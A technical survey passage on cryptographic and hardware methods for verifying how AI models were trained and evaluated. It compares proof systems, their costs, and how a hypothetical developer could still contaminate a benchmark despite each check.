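Between matrix products, a network applies activation functions. One of the most common, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Addition and multiplication can't directly test whether a number is negative. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) solve this by having the developer split each number into binary digits. With four digits worth 1, 2, 4 and −8, the number −5 is 1 + 2 − 8. The last digit is 1 only for negative numbers, so

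output = (1 − last digit) × number

The developer also proves that the digits represent the number and that each digit b satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1.

The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, uses the same digit, because a gradient passes through ReLU only where the original number was positive. The backward pass also adds a great deal of work, because a layer needs one matrix product in the forward pass but usually two in the backward pass, one for the gradients of its own weights and one for the gradients it passes to the layer below. These products use values from the forward pass, so the developer has to commit to those values and prove that both passes used the same ones. The optimizer adds more calculations. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning*, the system from Akgül and colleagues, covers AdamW, a widely used optimizer that divides by the square root of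 a running average.

Language models also rely on softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities:

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

They use it throughout their attention layers, which decide how much weight each token gives to earlier ones. An exponential isn't a sum or a product of its inputs, so the developer looks it up in a public table and proves that every pair of numbers it used is in the table. It can do this without revealing the pairs. Suppose a table contains the numbers 1 to 5 and the developer used 2, 2 and 5. Then, for every β,

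1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5) = 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5)

The left side lists the numbers used, and the right side lists table entries with a count for each. The verifier tests the equation at a random β. If the developer had used a 7, which is not in the table, no counts would make the two sides equal, except at a few values of β.

A precise exponential needs an impossibly large lookup table. Liao and colleagues split each input into five parts and use the fact that e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ = e⁻ᵃ × e⁻ᵇ to replace a single table of about 10²⁴ entries with five tables of 65,536 entries each. But the developer also has to prove that it split the input correctly, looked up each part, and multiplied the results.

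Rounding can also distort the division in softmax. *Trustless Audits* gives an example with two scores whose correct probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials are 500 and 1,000, which total 1,500. Dividing each by the total and rounding gives 0 and 1. Dividing the total by 1,000 first gives 1.5, which rounds to 2, so the probabilities come out as 1/4 and 1/2. ZkAudit instead multiplies the exponentials by 1,000 again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667. It also subtracts the largest score from all the others to keep the exponentials small, and has to prove that it picked the largest. Without these changes, the values went out of range and training failed.

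### One proof for many steps

A proof of inference covers one pass through the model. Allen and colleagues explain that training is harder to prove because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves random choices. A developer could give the verifier a separate proof for each step, but the verifier would then have to check thousands of proofs.

Sun and colleagues reduce this work by stacking calculations of the same shape. The developer has already committed to the values on both sides of every activation, so it can prove the layers and steps in any order. It can treat 1,024 matrix products from different layers and steps as one larger calculation, which adds ten rounds to a single sum-check instead of requiring 1,023 more proofs. A GPU can also process the whole stack in parallel. But the developer must keep the values from all the stacked steps until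 it makes the proof.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, use recursion instead. In their system, Kaizen, the proof after step 3 shows that a valid training step led from the second set of weights to the third, and that a valid proof exists for the second set. That earlier proof covers the first step in the same way. The verifier needs only the latest proof, which is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however many steps came before. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop training.

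*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) combines the proofs with Merkle trees. For a recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time, the final proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check. Akgül and colleagues fold the proofs of single steps into one proof per epoch, then combine these into a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes under 200 milliseconds to check. The mathematicians could check any of these proofs on a laptop, because Fernhill would do nearly all the computation.

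### Measured proving times

Two of the systems deal with LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning language models. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices, called adapters. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as the original matrix. The table gives the developer's proving time for each system.

| System | Model | What the time covers | Proving time |
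|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression with 1,024 features | Whole run on 262,144 records | 4,208 s |
| Sun and colleagues | 8-layer image network, 10 million parameters | One step with 64 images | Under 1 s |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11 image network, 10 million parameters | One step with 16 images | 22 min |
| *Trustless Audits* | MobileNet v2 image network | One step with 1 image | 48–328 s |
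| Li and Fan | Recurrent network, 12 million parameters | One step | 70 s |
| Liao and colleagues | Adapters for language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | One step with 1 text | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | Adapters of rank 8 and 16 for language models | One step at 2,048 tokens | 17–31 s |

Garg and colleagues' model used logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no predictions, and took about one second to train. Producing the proof took roughly 4,200 times as long. Checking the data took 3,690 seconds of that, and a developer could reuse those checks for another model trained on the same records. Proving the training itself took the other 518 seconds. Running the training without a proof, but in the 128-bit field that the proof requires, took 11.5 seconds. The proving total excludes a preparatory phase that can take place before the data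 arrives, which Garg and colleagues didn't time.

General-purpose proof systems produce very short proofs, but many keep a record of the entire calculation in memory. An earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model ran out of memory with only 2,000 data points. In another family of methods, the developer simulates several parties who share the data among them, commits to what each one sees, and opens a few of these records for the verifier. Such a proof is quicker to make, but its length grows in proportion to the calculation. Garg and colleagues combined the two approaches and got a proof of under 350 megabytes for a 4-gigabyte dataset.

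The table's times for Kaizen and for Sun and colleagues' system don't measure the same job. Kaizen takes over 80 seconds per image, more than 5,000 times as long as the other system, which takes less than a sixtieth of a second. But Kaizen's 22 minutes cover a step of a recursive proof that stays small over the whole run. Both networks have about 10 million parameters, but a convolutional network such as VGG-11 applies each filter at many positions in an image, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic. Sun and colleagues also wrote their software for graphics chips. *Trustless Audits* points out that neither system handles softmax, because both train classifiers with a simpler measure of error.

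The ZkAudit times depend mostly on the scale factor, which ranged from 2¹² to 2¹⁵. The proof is about 9 kilobytes and takes 10 milliseconds to check. With enough precision, the image models came within 0.7 percentage points of their accuracy with ordinary training. The researchers ran the whole training procedure but estimated the cost of proving all of it. The estimate was $282 for the cheapest run that came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary training.

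LoRA trains few weights, but every step still runs forward and backward through the full model, so Liao and colleagues' proving time doubles between the smallest and largest models. Computing the commitments takes even longer than proving. Together, they take over 13 minutes for a single step on a single text with OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model. The protocol, also known as VeriLoRA, produces a set of proofs for the steps instead of combining them into one, and verification takes two to four seconds per step.

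Akgül and colleagues report a much shorter time, even though they also prove the AdamW updates. Their literature review discusses Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping at length, though these have little to do with proofs of training, so it would be good for another group to reproduce the figures.

Proving a full training run is slow even for small models. A single pass over 50,000 training images in batches of 16 takes 3,125 steps, and proving them at Kaizen's speed would take 48 days.

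### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of training doesn't show that the committed data is clean. If the corpus contains a reworded version of problem 412 that an exclusion proof misses, Fernhill can train on it and still produce a valid proof of training. *Trustless Audits* makes a similar point about poisoned data, which someone has altered to change how a model behaves.

If Fernhill can choose the starting weights freely, it can also cheat by taking them from a model that has already trained on the thousand problems, and then proving an honest run on clean data.

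To rule this out for a model trained from scratch, Fernhill could derive the starting weights from a seed, as in Choi and colleagues' protocol, and include that calculation in the proof. ZkAudit also allows training to start from a public pretrained model, and Akgül and colleagues start from public weights. But publishing weights doesn't reveal what data they came from. Fernhill could prove every step of its adapter's training and still release a contaminated model if the base model was trained on the test. This matters less if the base model's developer published its corpus and a training record, as Gensyn did for OPEN-1B.

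The architecture usually has to be public as well. ZkAudit hides the weights but reveals how the layers fit together, which many developers regard as a trade secret.

### Fixed-point proofs and floating-point training

The proofs above use scaled whole numbers, but most models are trained on GPUs with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and let the decimal point move. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this difference is acceptable for proofs about a finished model's answers, but not for proofs about training, which are meant to show that a particular series of GPU operations took place.

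Fernhill can't train in floating point and then prove the run in fixed point, because the two computations would produce different weights. Even repeating a floating-point run often changes the weights. A fixed-point proof covers only weights from fixed-point training, so Fernhill would have to release those weights.

Fixed-point arithmetic works well enough for small models. Melissaris and colleagues rewrote XGBoost, a popular method that builds many decision trees, in fixed-point arithmetic and stayed within 1% of the usual accuracy. Akgül and colleagues' models were 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A large developer would lose more, because its chips are built for fast floating-point arithmetic and it would give up that speed for the entire training run.

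One alternative is to prove the floating-point operations exactly as the chip performed them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose doing this for randomly chosen entries in the calculation, though they haven't built the system. Their method requires training that anyone can repeat bit for bit.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Another approach lets the proof itself be approximate. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) replaces each exact comparison in the sum-check protocol with one that accepts a small difference, δ, so the developer and the verifier can use ordinary floating-point numbers.

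If the verifier tolerates small differences, a cheating prover can shrink its error each round until it is small enough to pass. Suppose Fernhill again falsely claims that the earlier sum of 23 is 24, but uses ordinary numbers instead of arithmetic modulo 97. It adds one half to its first formula and sends p(x) = 11.5 + 3x − 2x². The check passes because p(0) + p(1) = 11.5 + 12.5 = 24, and the next claim is off by only 0.5, whatever x the verifier picks. Fernhill then adds a quarter to the second formula, which leaves the last claim off by 0.25. If δ is 0.3, the verifier accepts. This doesn't work modulo 97, because one half is 49 there, and a claim that is off by 49 is just as wrong as one that is off by 1.

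Over 20 rounds, halving alone would shrink an error by a factor of about a million, and a cheat who gets favourable random choices can do better. Bitan and colleagues prove a limit on how likely this is. If the verifier's calculations have rounding error ε, it has at least an even chance of rejecting any claim that is off by more than roughly

2^(c × v × d) × v × d × ε

Here v is the number of rounds, d is the highest power of any variable, and c is a constant. The number of binary digits the parties need therefore grows with v × d. Numbers in bfloat16 have only eight significant binary digits, so Fernhill would have to calculate its proofs in a more precise format than it trains in.

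Sum-check alone proves one sum, but a training step chains many together. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extend the method to whole circuits, which are layered networks of additions and multiplications. The verifier always accepts an honest developer whose answer is within Δ₀ of the exact result, and almost always rejects any answer that is off by more than Δ. It may accept or reject answers that fall in between. To stop errors from adding up across layers, the researchers set the tolerances by working backward from the inputs. They also give a zero-knowledge version.

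These theorems describe how the work grows and don't give timings for a training step. The circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so ReLU and softmax would need a separate method. The gap between Δ₀ and Δ also widens quickly as circuits get deeper. If Δ₀ has to be large enough to accept bfloat16's rounding errors, Δ may be too large to rule out much cheating. Fernhill might avoid this problem by recalculating each step more precisely and proving that its recorded weights are close to the result.

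Covering a whole run with one approximate proof would be harder, because the weights from an honest run can drift too far from the result of exact arithmetic. Fernhill would probably have to prove each step separately, starting from the weights recorded before it, which would again allow small, deliberate shifts within the tolerance.

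## Proofs about the finished model

A full proof of training covers the whole history of the weights, so it takes longer to produce with each additional training step. Several other methods prove something about only the finished model, such as how well it predicts a given text. The work needed for such a proof does not depend on the number of training steps.

But different histories can lead to the same outcome. Suppose Fernhill trains on its January corpus and the mathematicians' thousand problems, but declares only the corpus. A sound proof of the history would expose this, but a proof about the outcome fails only if the extra problems changed what it measures.

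### Closeness to the best possible weights

For some simple models, the data almost completely determines the finished weights. The loss in logistic regression is convex (bowl-shaped), so training moves the weights towards the lowest point, w\*, from any start. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues prove that the finished weights w lie within a small distance ε of w\*.

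Nobody has to know where w\* is. The gradient is zero at the bottom of the bowl and grows with distance from it, so a small gradient means that the bottom is near. Developers often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small, and this guarantees that the gradient grows at a rate of at least λ. Therefore

‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

where ∇L(w) is the gradient over all the committed data. If λ is 0.5 and the gradient has size 0.004, the weights are at most 0.008 from the optimum. The developer calculates this gradient once and proves that it is small, with all rounding done so that errors can only make the proved distance larger.

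The distance also limits how much the predictions can differ. For a record x, the predicted probability is within 0.25 × ‖x‖ × ε of the optimal model's. With ε = 0.008 and ‖x‖ = 4, the difference is at most 0.8 percentage points.

This does give some evidence about undeclared data. If Fernhill trained such a model on extra records, training would end where the gradient on the extra records cancelled the gradient on the declared ones. The gradient on the declared data alone would then be as large as the gradient on the extra records, and the proof would fail if that was large. Fernhill could still pass if the extra records barely moved the weights, or if it trained on them first and then on the declared data until their effect had gone. In both cases the model would behave almost exactly like one trained only on the declared data. Together with an exclusion proof for the declared data, the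 gradient proof would therefore be enough to defend a score, though it wouldn't show that Fernhill had never used the extra records.

Tan and colleagues also wanted to stop developers from picking a convenient random seed. A developer can train many models, choose one that gives the prediction it wants, and honestly prove every step of that run. The researchers tested this with 1,000 seeds on five datasets. The table gives the share of confident predictions (those outside 45% to 55%) that at least one seed reversed. It then gives the share reversed by at least one of 1,000 random models within a distance of 0.1 from the optimum.

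| Dataset | Records | Features | Reversed by choice of seed | Reversed within ε = 0.1 | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 44 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 13 min |
| Bank | 45,211 | 51 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 23 min |
| Heart | 246,013 | 121 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 4.9 h |
| Chess1 | 524,287 | 19 | 13.5% | 2.5% | 1.7 h |
| Chess2 | 1,048,575 | 19 | 13.4% | 3.1% | 3.4 h |

None of the sampled models within a distance of 0.01 reversed a confident prediction, and the actual proofs achieved distances between 0.007 and 0.009. The calculation to be proved was smaller than the one needed to prove 1,000 passes through the data step by step. It was up to 246 times smaller when written as yes-or-no logic but at most 4.6 times smaller when written as arithmetic, so the saving depends heavily on the proof system.

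A language model's loss has many low points, so many different sets of weights, including some that had memorized the test, would give a small gradient on the January corpus. Tan and colleagues cite work that recasts certain neural networks as convex problems, but they say their method can't handle the networks that Kaizen covers.

The same group later proposed a measure for neural networks in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026). They apply a series of small disturbances to the finished weights, each based on a random batch of training data, and record how much the loss rises. Models that generalize well tend to stay stable, while overfitted models and those with hidden behaviour tend not to. Proving the measurement for the VGG-11 image network took 89 minutes, while proving 150 passes through the data step by step would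 take an estimated 118,671 hours, or about 13.5 years.

However, Tan and colleagues assume that someone has authenticated the committed dataset, and they exclude attacks in which the developer chooses or forges it, such as Fernhill's omission of the test. The measurement also uses only the declared data, so it wouldn't directly test how the model behaves on the thousand problems.

### Loss on text chosen by an auditor

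zkLLMPoT, the system from Liang and colleagues, works on language models. Its name includes "proof of training", but the training corpus doesn't appear anywhere in the statement it proves. The protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor decides what to measure, usually the loss, and what range of values to accept.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test sequences.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the result.

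The proof covers one forward pass, with no gradients or weight updates. For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving took 41 to 59 seconds on 512 tokens of text, and for a 13-billion-parameter model it took 131 seconds. Checking the proof took less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another two to three and a half minutes, but a developer has to do this only once per model.

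Liang and colleagues calculated these times by timing the main operations on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, estimating some of the rest from curves, and adding up the results. They haven't reported a complete proof for a real model, which may take longer.

Fernhill's contaminated model would pass easily. It learned from the whole January corpus, so it predicts the auditor's fresh text well, and the thousand extra problems don't make those predictions worse. The auditor could instead ask for the loss on the problems themselves, since Liang and colleagues suggest using an unusually low loss as a sign of memorization. At 131 seconds per 512 tokens, all 280,000 tokens would take about 20 hours. The mathematicians would get reliable figures for weights they can't see, but as with other tests of a finished model, an ordinary result wouldn't show that the problems were absent from training.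 Liang and colleagues also warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of where a model came from.

### Signed datasets

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) aims to tie a model's answers to an approved dataset without proving the training. In its example, a hospital commits to its patient records with a hash tree and signs the root along with a description of the data. A company fine-tunes a language model on the records, then gives users a proof with each answer so that they can check that the model learned from the hospital's data.

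For each layer, the company subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a list of changes, ΔW. It derives a list of random-looking numbers, v, from secret values used in its commitments to the signature and description. It then calculates

B = ΔW · v

and proves that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights, and that B is correct.

All of this would be true of any weights. Suppose a layer has two weights, v is (3, 5), and training on the hospital's records changes the weights by (0.2, −0.1). Then B is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If the company had trained on other data and changed the weights by (0.4, 0.3), B would be 2.7, and the proof would be just as valid. The calculation doesn't test whether the signed records could have produced the change.

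Namazi and colleagues prove their scheme sound, but by their definition a forgery succeeds only if it uses a description that the hospital never signed, so a company with a genuine signature can train on anything. Fernhill could get a signature on its January corpus, train on the corpus and the test, or on the test alone, and produce valid proofs for every answer. The proofs also don't show that the answers came from the committed weights. Namazi and colleagues suggest adding a proof of training and a proof of inference, which would supply the missing parts but require much more computation.

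They tested the scheme with Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions, and reported proving times of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop. They gave the same three times for models with 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, so at least one set of figures needs checking.

### Planted phrases

A customer who pays for fine-tuning may want to know whether the provider used their data at all. In *vTune*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues have the customer add a few examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger phrase with an unlikely phrase, the signature. Every added question ends with the same trigger, and every answer starts with the same signature. The customer later sends the model about ten questions with the trigger and checks whether the signature appears in the answers.

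In most tests, planted examples made up about 0.5% of the data. A provider who guessed the most likely signature had around a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing, based on an estimate of how predictable the phrase was. The method also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where every planted example the researchers tried produced the signature. The models did about as well at their ordinary tasks as models trained without the planted examples.

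The result is strong evidence that the planted examples were used, but weaker evidence that the rest of the customer's data was. In one experiment, five examples were enough to teach the habit, even in a dataset of 100,000. A random tenth of a dataset with 50 planted examples would contain five on average, so a provider who trained on only that tenth might well pass. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a missing signature doesn't show that the data went unused.

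Fernhill could plant phrases in its January corpus and use them to show that the model had trained on at least some of it. It would still pass this check if it added the thousand problems, because the phrases would remain intact. The method is more useful to the mathematicians, who could plant phrases like the nine-digit numbers in their own test and look for them in Fernhill's model.

*CapBencher* gives benchmark authors another way to detect whether a model trained on their benchmark's answers. They write questions with several correct answers and pick one at random as the official answer, which limits the likely score of a model that hasn't seen the official answers. With two equally good answers to each of a thousand questions, even a perfect model would score about 500 and would rarely exceed 550 by luck. If Fernhill's model scored 910, it would almost certainly have had access to the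 official answers. A score of 500 wouldn't rule out training on the benchmark, since the model might have trained on the questions without those answers.

### Proving a score

A developer can also prove that its answers to a test are correct. *P4Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, publishes the problems but keeps the answers private. Developers submit zero-knowledge proofs that they have correct answers, and anyone can check the proofs without learning the answers or trusting the people who run the benchmark.

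This requires problems whose answers are easy to check, and Zhao and colleagues use two such types. One asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. The other is the discrete logarithm, such as finding an x for which

5ˣ = 8 mod 23

The answer is 6, since 5⁶ is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. With very large numbers, finding x becomes extremely hard, but checking it stays easy. Most of the mathematicians' problems lack this property, because checking an answer usually means solving the problem or having an answer key.

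Keeping the answers private stops one developer's solutions from ending up in another's training data, but Fernhill could still work out the answers with ordinary software and train on them. A proof that an answer is correct doesn't show that a model found it, so Fernhill would also need to prove that the answer came from its committed weights.

Such proofs give a trustworthy score on any items chosen after Fernhill dated its weights. But Fernhill needs a proof for every answer, and proofs for long answers take a long time. Softmax accounts for more than half of the proving time in Liang and colleagues' estimates, and the time it takes grows with the square of the text's length. For OPT-1.3B, it would rise from about 35 seconds at 512 tokens to about two and a half hours at 8,192 tokens, and many current models write more than that before they answer.

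Fernhill may want protection too, since the mathematicians could show reviewers one test and give Fernhill a harder one. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes that a benchmark's owner commit to the test and then prove in zero knowledge that the evaluation used that test.

A program can also generate the test after Fernhill has committed. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) describes a program that hides logic puzzles in collections of invented letters and receipts. It proves that each puzzle has exactly one solution, and the same seed always produces the same puzzle. The mathematicians could take the seed from a public beacon the day after Fernhill dated its weights, and anyone could then regenerate the test and mark the answers. Fernhill couldn't have trained on those puzzles, but it could have trained on thousands of others from the same program. Eisner warns that this might fit a model to patterns in the program's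 puzzles, which would weaken the protection against contamination.

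## The cost for the largest training runs, and designs meant to lower it

Proofs about a finished model can't account for everything used to train it. Fernhill would have to prove the training run itself to do that, and the largest runs are far bigger than any that researchers have proved.

### The size of a frontier run

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run as of mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a newer figure from the New York Times of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

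Such figures are often rough. Epoch AI marks its estimates for several closed models as low-precision and infers some of them from benchmark scores. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies know the true numbers and could publish them right away.

Training GPT-6 Astra took about 26 times as many operations as training Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta published the details of the Llama run. It took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and used 15.6 trillion tokens. In batches of 16 million tokens, that is about a million steps.

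Epoch AI converts operations into dollars with the formula

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the Llama run would take 27 million chip-hours and cost $53 million, a little below the published range of $60 million to $120 million. A run of 10²⁷ operations would cost $1.4 billion on the same chips, though newer ones probably do the work for less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run by then had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

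### Two extrapolations

Garg and colleagues took about 4,000 times as long to prove the training of a logistic regression model as to train it. At the same ratio, proving a $100 million training run would cost about $400 billion.

That estimate could be far too high, because most of the proving time went into checking the data. A language model does much more arithmetic for each byte of data, so checking the data would take up little of the proving time. Proving the training alone took about 500 times as long as training, which would bring the cost down to $50 billion. But large runs use chips built for fast 16-bit matrix arithmetic, which proof systems can't fully use, so the true ratio could also be higher than Garg and colleagues' figure.

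Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate that zero-knowledge proofs multiply the computing cost by about 500,000. That would put the proof for a $100 million run at $50 trillion. They started from zkLLM, a system that proves a language model's answers, which took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Without a proof, the same type of chip can process 668 tokens per second. Baker and colleagues counted the 803 seconds as the time for one token:

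803 × 668 ≈ 536,000

However, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens. That is 0.39 seconds per token, or about 260 times as long as without a proof. The calculation also concerns inference, which has no backward pass or weight updates, so it is only an indirect guide to training.

Xia and colleagues ran several proof systems themselves and compared them with ordinary computation on the same machines. The table applies all these ratios to a $100 million training run.

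| Basis | Slowdown | Implied cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, whole proof | 4,000 | $400 billion |
| Garg and colleagues, training only | 500 | $50 billion |
| Baker and colleagues, as published | 500,000 | $50 trillion |
| Baker and colleagues, divided over 2,048 tokens | 260 | $26 billion |
| Xia and colleagues, one layer of inference | 249–341 | $25–34 billion |
| Xia and colleagues, one LoRA fine-tuning step | 5,000–11,100 | $500 billion–$1.1 trillion |

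The last two rows seem inconsistent. They imply that an ordinary fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens takes 0.023 seconds, while inference through a single layer takes 0.19 seconds. A fine-tuning step runs forward and backward through all the layers, so at least one of the rows probably compares different amounts of work. Even the lowest figure in the table is 250 times the training time.

### Checking, memory and storage

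The developer generates the proofs, but checking them can also take significant time. In Xia and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, checking the proof of one step took 12 to 47 seconds, or 14% to 31% of the proving time. At 47 seconds each, a million steps would take a verifier's machine about a year and a half. A recursive proof like Kaizen's avoids this because the verifier checks only the last proof, but the developer has to do more work.

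Too little memory can make a proof impossible to produce. The proof has to cover every intermediate value in the calculation, and these take up far more space than the model. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, they total about 2.9 terabytes. The proof fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. With a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, the same software ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte chip but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

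The developer also has to store whatever it may need for later proofs. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights is 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of a million steps would take 810 petabytes. At the price Baker and colleagues quote for solid-state drives, $90 for two terabytes, that would cost about $36 million. The optimizer state often takes up four times as much space as the weights.

### Where the proving time goes

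Xia and colleagues timed each part of the work, including recalculating the model in whole numbers, the sum-checks, the table lookups and the commitments. The developer also has to open the commitments, which means proving that it used the values it committed to.

No single part of the proof takes the most time in every case. In a proof of one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments took 47% of the time with 64 tokens and 26% with 2,048. Opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds in both cases, while opening the intermediate values rose from 6 seconds to 55. The fixed work on the weights is thus a smaller share of the total when a step has more tokens. But LoRA fine-tuning leaves most weights unchanged, so a developer can commit to them once. Pretraining changes every weight at every step, so Fernhill would need a new commitment each time.

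This limits how much special hardware can help. If a chip made all the openings in the 2,048-token proof instantaneous, the total time would fall from 253 seconds to 187. Real accelerators run into the same limit. One system for graphics chips made sum-checks eight times faster but complete proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Compared with an ordinary processor, a reconfigurable chip made commitments up to 264 times faster but a complete proof less than four times faster.

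Some designs for dedicated chips are claimed to produce complete proofs hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Their advantage over graphics chips, which developers already use for proving, is much smaller, at about 12-fold for one design and 46-fold for another. Of the 20 accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tried on neural networks, and only on image models. The whole proof would have to run 2,600 times faster to reduce a 260-fold overhead to 10% of the cost of training.

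Better software may help too, though it is hard to predict how much. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have saved time. Some did, but others added almost as much time as those saved, so the proof took 29.0 seconds instead of 29.1.

Changing the model's arithmetic may help more. If a model used whole numbers from the start, its ordinary calculations could supply the values for the proof. Attestable, a company that works with 8-bit whole numbers, reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. That is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM was with a smaller model, though Attestable used a newer chip. The result covers only inference, and Xia and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such formats are accurate enough for training.

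### Attested hardware

A chip can vouch for a calculation with far less work than a proof requires. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Some graphics chips, including NVIDIA's H100, offer similar protection, which the industry calls confidential computing. Fernhill could use it as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
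2. When Fernhill loads its training program, the hardware hashes the program and the chip's own firmware. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
3. The program reads the corpus, recomputes the Merkle root, and stops if it differs from the January root.
4. The program trains the model and hashes the final weights.
5. The chip signs an attestation, a statement that contains the measurement, the root and the hash of the weights.

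The mathematicians check the signature and the manufacturer's certificate. Someone they trust also has to read the program's code to learn what it does, and confirm that the code gives the same measurement. Allen and colleagues explain that this kind of hardware can hide the program, its inputs and its outputs, except for what it is set to reveal, so the corpus and weights can stay secret.

Unlike a spot check, the attestation covers every step. Fernhill would have to change the program to secretly add an extra batch, and that would change the measurement. Fernhill would still need an exclusion proof for the corpus. *Laminator*, a research system, uses such attestations to back up what developers publish about a model, such as which dataset they trained it on.

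A run on 16,384 chips is harder to protect than a program on one, because every chip and the connections between them would need protection. A single unprotected chip could send in gradients computed on the benchmark. Baker and colleagues planned to ask experts how likely it was that the H100's protection was secure, and how much it would slow down a large run.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a design that keeps most of the work outside the protected hardware. The developer fine-tunes the model on ordinary chips and saves the values that pass between blocks of the model. Protected hardware later reruns a random sample of blocks. According to Xia and colleagues, this added 11% to 36% to the training time. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it required 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 examples. Like other spot checks, it can miss false steps when there are only a few.

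All these designs require trusting the chips' manufacturer, which could keep copies of their private keys and sign false attestations. Anyone else who obtained a key could do the same, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of trusted hardware, in some cases extracting the keys. Baker and colleagues propose scanning chips to check that their layout matches a published design, but say this still needs research. They add that insecure chips may have to be replaced.

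Trusting the chip maker may be reasonable for a benchmark score, since NVIDIA has little to gain from helping Fernhill cheat. Governments that want to check on each other would find it harder to trust the chip maker. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies control these chips, and estimate that new ones designed for verification would take six to ten years.

### Sampled proofs with an outside witness

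The alternative from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combines zero-knowledge proofs with random sampling. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that also proved only randomly chosen parts of a training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues go further by sampling individual numbers within a step, and they add a witness that the developer doesn't control.

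Before training, Fernhill would publish a hash that combines its model design, dataset and starting weights. The description of the design, which also covers the settings, data order and how the chips share the work, stays private. A verifier learns little more than the number of layers and the model's rough size. This would remove one objection to earlier proofs of training, which is that they reveal the architecture.

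The auditor then picks random examples from the committed corpus, and Fernhill proves one training step on them. Fernhill can't prepare for this because it doesn't know which examples the auditor will choose. The proof connects the published hash to a real calculation before the main run begins.

During training, the chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer, such as the layer's input and output. Fernhill publishes the roots at every step in a chain, so it can't change earlier ones.

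Fernhill could still publish roots for a run that never took place. To prevent this, the auditor attaches network taps, devices that copy and hash the data passing between servers. The values in Fernhill's proofs have to match this traffic. The auditor can also use the taps to count the steps the cluster ran, because the servers exchange data at every step. Fernhill therefore couldn't add a step unnoticed and would have to tamper with a declared one. If the auditor can't install its own taps, attested network cards could hash the traffic, but the auditor would again have to trust a manufacturer.

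The auditor commits to a secret random seed before training starts and reveals it only once the chain is final. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers to check. Fernhill reruns the chosen calculations and proves that the results match its published roots.

### Proving the arithmetic a chip performed

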